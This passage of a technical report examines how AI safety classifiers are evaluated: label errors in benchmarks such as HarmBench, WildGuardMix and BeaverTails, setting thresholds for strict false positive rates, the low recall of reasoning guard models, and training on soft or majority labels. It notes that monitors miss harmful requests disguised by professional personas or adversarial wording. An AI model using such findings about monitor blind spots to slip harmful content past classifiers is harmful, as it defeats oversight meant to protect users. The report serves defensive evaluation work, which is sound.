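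*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system for applying written safety policies and includes an audit of existing dataset labels. The audit found that annotators of HarmBench, a safety benchmark, often missed violations hidden behind professional personas, while BeaverTails annotators labelled harmless requests unsafe because the topic was sensitive. Some of the audit's corrections are debatable. For example, it changes one response's label from safe to unsafe under a rule against defaming real people. The response accuses "a prominent US congress member" of taking bribes, but the quoted passage names nobody.

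*Paved with True Intents* reports that new annotators disagreed with the original label on 27.5% of the prompts they saw from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for safety classifiers. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Adversarial prompts, which try to disguise what the user wants, were changed from safe to harmful more often than other prompts (18.7% compared with 7.0%). These rates are too high for the whole collection because the annotators were deliberately given hard prompts. Some of the disagreements also aren't label errors. With a kappa of 0.55, two of the new annotators would disagree with each other on up to 22.5% of prompts, so much of the 27.5% may be differences of opinion.

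### Setting a threshold on a finite test set

Chance adds to the problem, because the threshold for a strict FPR depends on very few texts. If a classifier flags ten of 10,000 texts labelled harmless, the 95% confidence interval for its true FPR runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, even with perfect labels. With only 1,000 such texts, an FPR of 0.1% is a single flag, so one hidden positive can set the threshold. In the earlier example with 50 hidden positives, the perfect classifier's measured recall would average about 18% but could easily be 10% on one test set and 30% on another, depending on which harmful texts were mislabelled.

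Operators who need a guarantee can use what statisticians call Neyman–Pearson classification, which caps one type of error and minimizes the other. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, describe a standard method and adapt it to wrong labels. They wrote it for cases such as cancer diagnosis, where the error to cap is a missed tumour, but the mathematics is the same for false alarms. The standard method scores n held-out texts labelled harmless and sorts the scores. It then picks the lowest of these scores that, used as a threshold, keeps the FPR at or below α with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This is possible only if

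n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 0.1%, the sample must contain at least 2,995 harmless texts. At that minimum size, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, so that none of the texts are flagged. With 10,000 texts, up to four may score above the threshold, rather than the ten that would be 0.1% of the sample. With 100,000 texts, about 83 may.

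If some of the labels are wrong, this method still keeps the true FPR below the target, but it greatly reduces recall. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 for one class and 2 for the other, and 15% of the labels in each class are wrong. A threshold of 2.52 gives a measured FPR of 5%, but the true FPR is only 0.6%. Recall at this threshold is 30%. With correct labels, the threshold could have been lower and recall would have been 64%.

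Their adapted method estimates the gap between the measured and true FPR, which is

a × (measured recall − measured FPR) / (1 − a − b),

and relaxes the threshold accordingly. To keep the guarantee, the user must supply values of a and b that are no higher than the true ones. An unbiased estimate isn't good enough, because it is too high about half the time and the threshold is then too lenient. In a simulation with unbiased estimates, the method failed to control the error rate with the promised confidence. With deliberately low estimates, an operator gets back some of the lost recall and keeps the guarantee. The method assumes that errors are random within each class, however. If they cluster on borderline texts, it can overestimate the gap even when a and b are exactly right.

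### Cleaning the labels that set the threshold

Only the hidden positives with high scores affect a strict threshold, so an evaluator can correct most of the distortion by checking a few texts. Bashari and colleagues have people label the 50 highest-scoring items in the reference set, then remove only the confirmed outliers. They tested this at a target FPR of 1%, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal items and images from six other collections as the outliers. In the table, "extra detections" are relative to using the contaminated set unchanged.

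| Hidden outliers in the reference set | True FPR without cleaning | Extra detections with a perfectly clean set | Extra detections after 50 checks | True FPR if the top scorers are deleted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 17% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 55% | 52% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 96% | 79% | 3.6% |

With the 50 checks, the true FPR stayed between 0.8% and 1.0%. Starting over with 50 random items did not work, because 50 items are too few to set a threshold for a 1% FPR. The theoretical guarantee holds only when the number of checks is no larger than the number of flags the target FPR would allow, which is ten for 10,000 texts at 0.1%. In one experiment, though, the method still controlled the FPR with more checks than that.

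The last column of the table shows the effect of deleting the top-scoring items without human checks. This removes normal items along with the outliers, and those normal items are the ones that would have caused false alarms. Relabelling texts automatically has the same problem. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) analyses this problem for Amazon's cloud business, where the hidden positives are fraudulent accounts that nobody has caught yet.

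Suppose an evaluator knows that a test set contains 50 hidden positives and relabels the 50 highest-scoring "harmless" texts as harmful. If 30 of these are hidden positives, the other 20 are false alarms that now count as correct flags. At any threshold that flags only relabeled texts, the measured FPR is zero, while the true FPR may be as high as 0.2%. The 20 hidden positives the evaluator missed have lower scores, so they don't raise the measured FPR enough to compensate.

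Tittelfitz proves that this is the worst case. He compares all methods that relabel the right number of items, make the same number of mistakes and leave the positive labels alone. For such a method,

true FPR − estimated FPR = c × (P₁ − P₂),

where c is the share of items labelled positive after cleaning, P₁ is the chance that the classifier flags an item wrongly relabelled as positive, and P₂ is the chance that it flags a hidden positive left in place. A method whose mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's scores makes P₁ and P₂ equal, and the estimate is then correct. Cleaning with the classifier under test makes P₁ as large as possible and P₂ as small as possible, so no comparable method gives a lower estimate of the FPR. It also overestimates recall by the largest possible amount.

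He suggests training many small models on separate slices of the data and having them vote on which labels to change. Their mistakes should be less correlated with the scores of the classifier under test. The table compares this with other methods. CleanLab, a popular tool, uses the classifier's own scores but usually changes fewer labels.

| Method | Amazon data, true FPR 1% | Amazon data, true FPR 8% | Card payments, true FPR 1% |
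|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 2.9% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| CleanLab | 2.3% | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Votes of small models | 0.2% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Classifier under test | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

The votes gave an almost exact estimate for card payments, where Tittelfitz had hidden 30% of the fraud himself, but on the Amazon data their estimate was off by a factor of five at a true FPR of 1%. An operator who trusted that estimate would lower the threshold and get far more false alarms than planned. Models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, and training them on separate slices only partly prevents this. This is also a concern for a safety classifier if its developers clean its test set with a similar language model.

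### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) contains the most detailed published review of label errors for a safety classifier. It describes two open classifiers for users' prompts, developed by the company Astroware AI. The developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which a classifier's output differed from the label in an English benchmark, and judged each against their own written policy. They found 731 label errors (51.5%), 648 classifier mistakes and 41 cases too ambiguous to decide.

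Most of the errors were harmless prompts labeled harmful. Label errors made up 77% of apparent misses, including requests for "a joke about men" and a plan for world domination, but only 3% of apparent false alarms. After corrections, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its FPR from 4.3% to 3.2%. The developers attribute the imbalance to annotators' caution, which leads them to label borderline prompts harmful. But the labels needn't be very bad to produce this pattern of misses. If about 8% of the benchmark's harmful labels were wrong at random, a classifier that correctly let nearly all of those prompts through and caught almost 98% of real harm would show the same pattern. As a classifier improves, label errors make up a larger share of its remaining apparent misses.

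Some of the published figures are inconsistent. In the benchmark cycle with published coverage, the developers reviewed 74% of the misses. If 77% of those were label errors, correcting them would lower the miss rate to about 4.3%, not the published 3.1%. The developers attribute the lower FPR to relabelled misses enlarging the pool of harmless prompts. That explanation requires the pool to grow by about a third, but the published precision, recall and FPR imply growth of less than 5%. Averaging over benchmarks with different mixes of prompts may explain both gaps. Still, the review supports the claim that many apparent misses were label errors better than it supports the exact corrected rates.

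Even though only 3% of the false alarms were label errors, they can matter at a low FPR. The smaller model flagged 4.3% of the prompts labelled harmless, and 3% of that is 0.13% of all such prompts, which is more than an FPR target of 0.1% allows. If the mislabelled prompts have the highest scores, they would use up the whole allowance before the classifier raised one real false alarm. If they are spread evenly among the flagged prompts, they would use up only 3% of it. Random errors fall between these cases, and with them a perfect classifier would show a recall of roughly two-thirds on this benchmark at an FPR of 0.1%.

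*GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another safety classifier, also reviews some of its classifier's errors on five benchmarks and describes "a notable portion" of the false positives as debatable. It concludes that the classifier's true FPR is lower than the measured one, but doesn't give the number of debatable cases. The two reviews used different benchmarks and policies, so they don't establish a typical value of a.

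### Why reviewing only the failures flatters a classifier

HaloGuard's developers judged the benchmark labels by the policy they had used to generate HaloGuard's training data. If a benchmark's creators meant to forbid jokes about men, their label is correct under their own policy, and the disagreement is about the rules. A company that enforces HaloGuard's policy may still prefer the corrected figures. But those figures are less useful for comparing HaloGuard with its competitors, because the developers scored the competitors against the original labels.

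More generally, reviewing only a classifier's failures can find cases wrongly counted as failures, but it misses cases where the classifier and the label are wrong in the same way, because those count as successes. These errors are likely when the same keywords influence both, as *CourtGuard*'s examples from BeaverTails suggest.

The 11,000 texts from the first section show how much this can matter. The classifier flagged 600 of the 1,000 texts labelled harmful and 100 of the 10,000 labelled harmless. Suppose a review of the 500 apparent errors finds that 20 of the 100 false alarms are harmful and 100 of the 400 misses are harmless. Suppose also that, among the texts where the classifier and the labels agree, 30 of the 600 flagged texts are harmless and 50 of the 9,900 unflagged texts are harmful.

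| Labels used | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 1.0% |
| Failures corrected | 67% | 0.8% |
| All errors corrected | 63% | 1.1% |

Correcting only the labels on the failures lowers the FPR, while correcting all the wrong labels raises it above the original figure. HaloGuard's developers call their corrected figures conservative because they left the ambiguous and unreviewed failures uncorrected, but those figures don't account for wrong labels among the apparent successes.

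### A fairer review

A fair review has to include a random sample of cases where the classifier and the label agree. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) is a good example. A language model labelled conversations between software developers, and a second model flagged doubtful labels for people to check. The researchers also checked 5,000 of the 122,883 conversations that the second model had not flagged. Of the 200 labelled toxic, 7 were not (3.5%). Of the 4,800 labelled non-toxic, 4 were toxic (0.08%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02% to 0.21%). If nearly all of the 122,883 were labelled non-toxic, about 100 of them were mislabelled toxic conversations.

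For the 11,000 texts, reviewers could check all 500 failures, 200 of the agreed flags and 2,000 of the texts that both the classifier and the labels passed. The evaluator would then weight each group by its true size. The sample of passed texts would contain about ten hidden positives, enough to place the true recall between about 60% and 65%. The passed texts matter much more when harm is rare. On the imaginary service with 1,000 known harmful messages a day, if reviewers found that 0.05% of the other traffic was hidden positives, and the classifier had missed all of them, recall would fall from 60% to 40%.

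The evaluator should hide the original label and the classifier's verdict from the reviewers, and mix the disputed texts with undisputed ones. Reviewers who see only disputed texts and know the classifier's verdict can easily drift towards agreeing with it. At least two people who didn't build the classifier should judge each text independently, under a policy fixed before the review begins. The evaluator should keep a category for texts that the policy doesn't settle and calculate the results twice, counting those texts as harmful and then as harmless, since a handful of them could decide whether a classifier meets a false positive rate target of 0.1%.

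An evaluator comparing several classifiers should pool their disputed texts and score every classifier against the same corrected labels. Otherwise the developer who reviews the most failures gets the largest improvement. This takes little work at a low FPR. If five classifiers each flag 0.3% of 10,000 texts labelled harmless, reviewers have at most 150 texts to check, and they will find every hidden positive that affects the measured FPR at that threshold or any stricter one.

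## How much harm current safety classifiers catch at a 1% false positive rate

Few studies report how much harm a safety classifier catches at a strict false positive rate (FPR). Even *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers prompts, written reasoning and final answers, compares classifiers by the errors in their yes-or-no verdicts. Chegini and colleagues did report recall at a strict FPR, and their fine-tuned Llama-3-8B lost most of its recall when they tightened its threshold. However, their full results suggest that much of this loss came from how the classifier produced its scores.

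### Recall with and without written reasoning

The training data came from GuardReasoner, a collection of about 127,000 prompts and replies with safety labels and a written explanation for each. Chegini and colleagues tested the classifier in two modes. In one it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, and in the other it gave the verdict immediately. The score in both modes was the probability the model gave to "Unsafe" as its answer rather than "Safe". These are the averages over nine test sets, weighted by size:

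| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 3.7% | 19.8% |

A developer who chose by accuracy would have the classifier reason before answering, but at a 1% FPR it would then catch about a third as much harm as it would by answering directly. Three larger models built for reasoning (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled DeepSeek-R1) showed the same pattern without fine-tuning. Their recall at a 1% FPR was 32–40% when they answered directly and 8–22% when they reasoned first.

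When Llama-3-8B answered directly, before any fine-tuning, it called 1,095 safe texts unsafe. Reasoning fixed 705 of these errors and introduced only 63 new ones, but the remaining errors get very high scores. Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each word and asked the model for a verdict. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The average probability over all false positives also rose steadily towards 100%.

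A strict threshold works only if the harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags score lower than most of the harmful ones. Reasoning pushes nearly all scores close to 0 or 1, so they are little more informative than a yes or no. If the fine-tuned classifier had given only yes-or-no answers, an operator could have reduced its FPR from 15.3% to 1% only by dropping flags at random, which would have cut its recall from 76.9% to about 5%. Its actual recall at a 1% FPR was 13.8%, so the scores did help separate harmful from harmless texts among those flagged, but not well.

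The extreme case is XSTest, a set of replies to prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals. At its default threshold, the reasoning classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies. At an FPR of 1% it caught none, because at least four harmless replies matched or outscored every harmful one. Without reasoning, it caught 78%.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 works even worse. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's average recall at a 1% FPR was 30.6% using the probability of its answer and 10.0% using its stated confidence. Stated confidence gave zero recall on five of the nine test sets. The two scores mostly ranked texts alike, with a correlation of 0.86, but stated confidence takes few distinct values, so many texts tie for the highest score and the operator has to flag all of them or none.

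### Differences between test sets

Recall varies widely around the 40% average. This table shows recall at a 1% FPR, with the last column giving the best result among the fine-tuned Llama and the three larger models, with or without reasoning.

| Test set | Texts | Llama with reasoning | Llama without reasoning | Best of four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 27.3% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
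| WildGuardTest | Prompts | 23.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Aegis | Prompts | 22.4% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | 19.0% | 42.1% | 52.9% |
| XSTest | Replies | 0.0% | 78.2% | 92.3% |
| BeaverTails | Replies | 8.4% | 30.7% | 41.1% |
| HarmBench | Replies | 0.0% | 21.2% | 30.4% |
| WildGuardTest | Replies | 6.1% | 21.2% | 23.5% |
| SafeRLHF | Replies | 1.9% | 13.0% | 16.7% |

Except on XSTest, recall is much lower on replies than on prompts. Raters also agree less about replies, but the difference is small on WildGuardTest. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for replies, with three people labeling each item. Disagreement could still explain the gap in recall, because kappa doesn't determine the recall limit, but replies may instead be harder for these models to judge.

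Some of these figures rest on very few harmless texts. The published percentages for Aegis are consistent with a test set of 232 harmful and 127 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% allows only one false alarm, and the 95% confidence interval for the true FPR is 0.02% to 4.3%. XSTest allows three false alarms among 368 harmless replies, which gives an interval of 0.2% to 2.4%. (Rao and colleagues report 368 harmful and 78 harmless replies, but they seem to have swapped the counts, because every recall figure from Chegini and colleagues is a multiple of 1/78.) Both sets are too small to allow any false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%, so the recall reported at that rate is the recall with no false alarms.

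The choice of harmless texts matters as much as their number. Rao and colleagues included harmless prompts that look harmful, which makes a 1% FPR much harder to meet than in ordinary traffic. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, instead set thresholds for a 1% FPR on 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. At those thresholds, four current classifiers caught between 74% and 89% of 647 directly worded harmful requests. These figures and those in the table are both labelled "recall at 1% FPR", but they come from different tests.

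### A small classifier that outperforms a reasoning one

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained a much smaller model, LeanGuard, on the GuardReasoner data, using the labels but not the explanations. LeanGuard is an encoder with 395 million parameters. It reads a text in one pass and scores each label instead of writing an answer, so it uses about a hundredth of the computation.

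LeanGuard and a GuardReasoner model three times its size have nearly the same F1, which combines precision and recall (82.9 versus 82.1). At an FPR of 1%, however, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and GuardReasoner's was 10.1%. Rescaling the scores couldn't close this gap, because it wouldn't change the order of the texts. Na reports one figure for each classifier, with no breakdown by test set, so LeanGuard may be better on all of the sets or only on a few large ones.

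Besides reasoning, the two classifiers differ in architecture and pretraining text, as Na acknowledges. Na's controlled comparison of the same Llama model with and without reasoning found almost identical F1 scores (81.4 for both), but it didn't measure recall at a low FPR. The experiments by Chegini and colleagues are better evidence that reasoning itself lowers recall at a low FPR.

The two studies differ on how much the reasoning affects the verdict. Na found that the verdict was mostly settled before the reasoning began. Regenerating the reasoning changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs, and a simple readout of the model's internal state gave the same average confidence, 0.67, near the start and at the end. Chegini and colleagues found that the probability of "Unsafe" rose during the reasoning. They measured the probability of the answer itself and looked only at false positives,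 so both findings could be right. If they are, the model's internal state may retain a graded judgment that its final answer no longer reflects.

### What the label noise test measures

Na also tested how wrong training labels affect LeanGuard by flipping a random share of them. Its F1 fell from 83.0 with the original labels to 82.2 with 10% flipped, 81.5 with 20% and 80.6 with 30%. Na concludes that the classifier is robust to label noise.

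That conclusion holds for F1 at the default threshold, but Na doesn't report how the flips affected recall at a 1% FPR. Random flips hardly affect yes-or-no decisions, but they bring high probabilities closer together. With 30% of labels flipped, probabilities of 99% and 90% become 70% and 66%, so the classifier needs more data to learn which text should rank higher. A strict threshold depends on that ranking, so LeanGuard could have lost much more recall at a 1% FPR than its F1 suggests. Real labelling mistakes are also less random than Na's flips.

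### What follows from two models with the same labels

Rater disagreement sets the same recall limit for every classifier tested on the same labelled texts. If a model reaches 40% recall without reasoning and 13.8% with it, the limit must be at least 40%, so at least 26 percentage points of the shortfall with reasoning must come from the classifier. The same reasoning applies to LeanGuard and its competitor, provided that Na scored both on the same texts.

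Changing a model's instructions can raise its recall even when the labels stay the same. Chegini and colleagues told two reasoning models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, at an FPR of 1%, this raised QwQ-32B's recall from 21.5% to 40.1% and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. More training can also raise recall. Karne retrained one classifier and raised its recall from 24% to 89% on harmful requests that a language model was willing to answer, although the retrained classifier also flagged some harmless text.

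These results don't show how much of the remaining 60% a better classifier could catch. The fine-tuned Llama, K2-Think and DeepSeek-R1 all average almost exactly 40% without reasoning, but this doesn't establish a ceiling, because the models do well on different test sets. K2-Think beats the fine-tuned Llama by 11 points on OpenAI Moderation and loses to it by 14 on ToxicChat. Taking the best model for each test set raises the simple average from 42.6% for the fine-tuned Llama to 48.2%, so at least some of the sets have room for improvement.

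The best recall on a test set is therefore a lower bound on its recall limit, subject to sampling error. The bound is 63% for ToxicChat and 17% for SafeRLHF. A low bound doesn't imply a low limit, because there may not yet be a good classifier for those texts. The bounds may be slightly too high, because picking the best of several results favours lucky ones. Chegini and colleagues also report recall at thresholds fitted to each test set, whereas an operator must choose a threshold in advance. For XSTest, catching 72 of 78 harmful replies gives a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%, which doesn't include the uncertainty in the threshold.

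Wrong labels add a further complication, since they can hold measured recall well below what a classifier really catches.

### Which test sets have the votes

An evaluator needs the individual votes behind the labels to measure how far these classifiers fall short of the limit. Each final label in WildGuardTest is the majority vote of three annotators, after Rao and colleagues removed items on which no two annotators agreed. The label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. It is unclear whether the votes behind ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation are public.

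BeaverTails exists in two versions. In *BEAVERTAILS*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) assigned one crowdworker to each of the 30,207 question-and-answer pairs in the smaller version, so each reference label is a single vote. Chegini and colleagues probably used this version, because they trained on 27,200 examples, about the number left after setting aside the usual 3,000 for testing. The larger version has 333,963 labelled pairs but only 99,734 distinct ones, so it appears to list each vote separately. If it does, an evaluator could recover the vote counts by grouping identical pairs.

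Crowdworkers in the larger version of the dataset agreed on the safety label 81.7% of the time. At that rate, relabelling the smaller version with new workers would change about 5,500 labels. This is within the range of 3,000 to 6,000 that *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* suggests based on disagreement between language models.

This agreement rate also gives a rough upper bound on recall. If one worker calls a pair harmless, a second worker will call it harmful about 20% of the time. A classifier with a 1% FPR must leave 99% of the harmless votes unflagged, so it also misses every harmful vote on the same pairs. Even with the most favourable distribution of votes across pairs, it would miss about 20% of all harmful votes, which limits recall on BeaverTails to at most about 80%. This assumes that the published rate measures agreement between two workers and also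 applies to the smaller version of the dataset. The best classifier in the table reached 41%, so the limit lies between 41% and about 80%.

Aegis is the most promising of the common test sets. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) collected about 26,000 interactions between people and language models for *Aegis*. The public release includes at least three people's labels for each item, according to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024). An evaluator could use the training items as well as the small test set, since the calculation involves no classifier. After removing duplicates and ambiguous items, Zheng and colleagues had 9,674 left, of which 3,618 were labelled safe. An FPR of 1% on those safe items would allow 36 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate, although three votes per item would make the estimate too generous.

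The evaluator would also have to decide how to turn the votes into labels. Zheng and colleagues kept the label "safe" only if the other annotators agreed with it. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), which uses the later Aegis 2.0, takes the majority and counts ties as unsafe. If 30% of people would call a prompt harmful and three randomly chosen people vote, the prompt gets the label "harmful" 66% of the time under Zheng and colleagues' rule and 22% of the time under majority voting. The two rules therefore give different recall limits, and a classifier's recall under one rule can't be compared with the limit under the other.

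## Whether training on vote shares or on individual raters helps

A developer who keeps the individual votes can train a classifier on them instead of on one label per text. Many researchers recommend this for subjective tasks, and at least six experiments published in 2026 compare the two approaches. None of the experiments reports recall at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). In theory, the choice of approach should make little difference to that recall when data is plentiful, although it could matter in a few situations.

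### Three ways to train on a 2–1 vote

Suppose two of three raters call a comment harmful, and let q be the probability of "harmful" that the classifier predicts. Training usually adjusts q to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a label c is

loss = −c log q − (1 − c) log(1 − q).

With majority labels, c is 1, so the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, as it would if all three raters had agreed. With soft labels, c is 2/3, and the loss is lowest when q is 2/3. If q is 0.8, training on the majority label raises it and training on the soft label lowers it.

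The third method gives the classifier a shared network that processes the text and a separate output for each rater. For this comment, the outputs for the two raters who voted "harmful" have a target of 1, and the dissenter's output has a target of 0. Training ignores the outputs for raters who never saw the comment. For a new comment, the classifier predicts every rater's vote and averages the predictions. If all the outputs had to be equal, the three losses would add up to three times the soft-label loss, so this method differs from soft labels only when it learns differences between raters.

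Developers can also get the effect of soft labels from ordinary yes/no training. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) randomly draw one of each item's votes as its label at the start of each pass through the data. The comment above would be labeled harmful in about two-thirds of the passes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that the expected loss equals the soft-label loss.

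### Why the ranking should stay the same

With unlimited data, a flexible enough classifier learns the average label of texts like the one it is scoring. For soft labels, that average is the vote share, p. For majority labels from three raters, it is the probability that at least two of them call the text harmful, which is 3p² − 2p³, as shown in the derivation of the recall limit. Wulczyn and colleagues likewise describe their classifier's score as the predicted fraction of raters who would call a comment an attack when it is trained on vote shares, and as the probability that most of them would when it is trained on majority labels.

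The second quantity rises whenever the first does, so both classifiers put texts in the same order. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would select different texts with each classifier, since a text with a vote share of 0.75 scores 0.75 on one and 0.84 on the other. But an operator who sets each threshold to give the same FPR will flag the same texts with both, so the ROC curve, the AUC and low-FPR recall are identical. Averaging one output per rater also gives p if the raters are a fair sample, so it produces the same curve.

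The argument holds only if the number of raters doesn't depend on the text. Jigsaw, for example, assigned extra raters to comments on which the first few raters disagreed. A comment with a vote share of 0.8 and three raters gets the majority label "harmful" 90% of the time, while one with a vote share of 0.75 and nine raters gets it 95% of the time. A classifier trained on these majority labels would rank the second comment higher, even though its vote share is lower. Soft labels avoid this, because the expected fraction of harmful votes doesn't depend on the number of raters.

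Very large panels cause a different problem. As a panel grows, texts with vote shares of 0.6 and 0.95 both become almost certain to be labeled "harmful", so majority labels become less useful for training the classifier to rank the second text above the first.

### Where a gain could come from

Real training sets are limited, and soft labels use them more efficiently. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a simplified case in which all raters judge texts by the same linear score, with some randomness. Given enough texts, logistic regression then learns the same ranking from majority labels as from all the votes, but it needs more texts to reach the same accuracy. With m votes per text, the variance of the error in the ranking is roughly proportional to 1/m when the model uses every vote and to 1/√m when it uses only the majority. Going from 4 votes per text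 to 16 would cut the variance to about a quarter with every vote, but only to about half with the majority.

That advantage depends on the model correctly describing how people vote. If it doesn't, for instance because some raters are more erratic than others, extra votes per text eventually stop helping the model that uses all of them, while a model trained on majority labels keeps improving at its slower rate. Cheng and colleagues therefore see some practical value in cleaning labels when nobody can model the raters' uncertainty well.

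Majority labels lose the most information about texts that nearly everyone calls harmful. With three raters per text, a vote share of 0.95 gives a 0.993 probability that the majority label is "harmful", and a vote share of 0.99 gives 0.9997. Suppose the training set has 100 texts of one kind with a vote share of 0.95 and 100 of another kind with a vote share of 0.99. Soft labels from three raters would record about 15 dissenting votes on the first kind and 3 on the second. Nearly half the time, the majority labels would be "harmful" for all 200 texts, and the classifier could not learn from them which kind to rank higher.

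Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, quantifies this loss. A majority label from three raters keeps 75% of the information in their votes when p is 0.5, but only 18% when p is 0.95 and 4% when p is 0.99. Estimating a vote share near 0.99 with the same precision would take about 26 times as many texts with majority labels as with soft labels. A classifier may partly compensate for the lost information by extrapolating from texts with less extreme vote shares, as logistic regression does in the simplified case above.

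This detail affects recall only when the FPR target is very strict. In the four-group example, suppose half of the 500 most harmful texts had a vote share of 0.99 and the other half 0.91, instead of 0.95 for all 500. At an FPR of 0.01%, a classifier that ranked them correctly would have a recall of 16%, compared with 9% for one that couldn't tell them apart. At 0.1%, both would reach 30%, because they would flag all 500 texts.

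Training on individual raters could also help if developers don't assign raters to texts at random. Suppose strict raters label most of the comments about politics and lenient raters label most of those about sport. A political comment that 50% of all raters would call harmful might get 70% of the votes it receives, and a sports comment that 60% would call harmful might get 40%. Soft labels and majority labels would both rank the political comment as more harmful. A classifier with one output per rater could learn that the two groups have different standards, predict how every rater would label each comment, and rank the sports comment higher, but only if enough raters had labelled comments of both kinds.

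When the same few people rate every text, the best ranking may depend on how the developer combines their votes. Suppose two members of a three-person panel always call a certain joke harmful and the third never does, while each member independently has a 70% chance of calling a certain insult harmful. The average vote share is 67% for the joke and 70% for the insult, so the insult ranks higher under soft labels. But a majority will always call the joke harmful and has only a 78% chance of calling the insult harmful, so the joke ranks higher under majority labels. Which ranking is better depends on whether the classifier is scored against the panel's majority, which favors flagging the joke, or against one random member, which favors flagging the insult.

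Combining labels from different sources can even give a ranking that is not the best for any of them. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) constructs an example of six items with two labels each. The best ranking for the sum of the two labels has an AUC of 0.656 on each label, but another ranking does better on both (0.657 and 0.659). The difference is tiny, but it shows that the equal-ranking argument requires interchangeable raters.

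### Experiments with soft labels

Wulczyn and colleagues found the most consistent improvement in ranking for a harm classifier. They trained four kinds of model on Wikipedia comments with ten votes each, once on majority labels and once on vote shares, and scored both versions against the majority:

| Model | AUC, majority labels | AUC, vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 0.946 | 0.956 |
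| Logistic regression on characters | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Neural network on words | 0.953 | 0.962 |
| Neural network on characters | 0.959 | 0.966 |

Training on vote shares did better in every comparison, although the second difference is only 0.0006. It did so even though the models were scored against the majority label, which suggests that the extra detail in vote shares helped them learn from limited data. However, a gain of 0.007 in AUC could mean that average recall below a 1% FPR rose by 69 percentage points or that it didn't rise at all.

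*Can we get smarter than majority vote?* (Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, 2022), a study at Twitter with more data, found almost no difference. The study fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, on about 380,000 tweets to detect "marginally abusive" content. The median tweet had five raters. Switching from majority labels to soft labels raised the AUC from 0.9829 to 0.9836 and the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.6811 to 0.6832. The second gain is smaller than the gap between two differently tuned runs of the paper's baseline.

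The area under the precision–recall curve is the closest measure in these experiments to recall at a low FPR. Only 2.5% of the test labels were positive, so a classifier with 70% recall at a 1% FPR would have a precision of 64%. For such a classifier, most of the area would come from thresholds with an FPR below 1%. If soft labels had greatly improved recall at those thresholds, the area should have risen by more than 0.002. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag also report that their baseline performed about as well with 80% of the training data, so they probably had enough data that using votes more efficiently no longer mattered. They suggest that individual labels might help more when data is scarce.

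Recent studies provide less evidence about ranking. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small networks on three datasets: 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 raters each, 3,700 texts rated for politeness by about seven people each, and 1,103 difficult photographs from CIFAR-10H. They measured KL divergence, the amount by which the soft-label loss exceeds its lowest possible value. Soft labels reduced it by 13% for sentence pairs, 16% for politeness and 32% for photographs. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but these three figures average about 20%.

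Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and didn't change significantly on the other two datasets. Singh and colleagues recommend soft labels for judgments of safety and toxicity, but none of their data concerns harm, and they report no measure of ranking.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also used CIFAR-10H, and their results are useful for developers with few votes per item. They scored each method by its average cross-entropy against the full distribution of votes (lower is better). With all of the roughly 50 votes per photograph, soft labels scored 0.510, randomly drawn votes 0.505 and majority labels 0.728. With only five votes, random draws did better than soft labels (0.560 versus 0.586). A fraction based on five votes can be far from the true vote share, and repeatedly training on it may make the network fit that error. Drawing single votes at random seems to reduce this effect.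 With only five runs per setting, no single difference could be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The study reports accuracy and calibration but no ROC measure.

### Experiments with one output per rater

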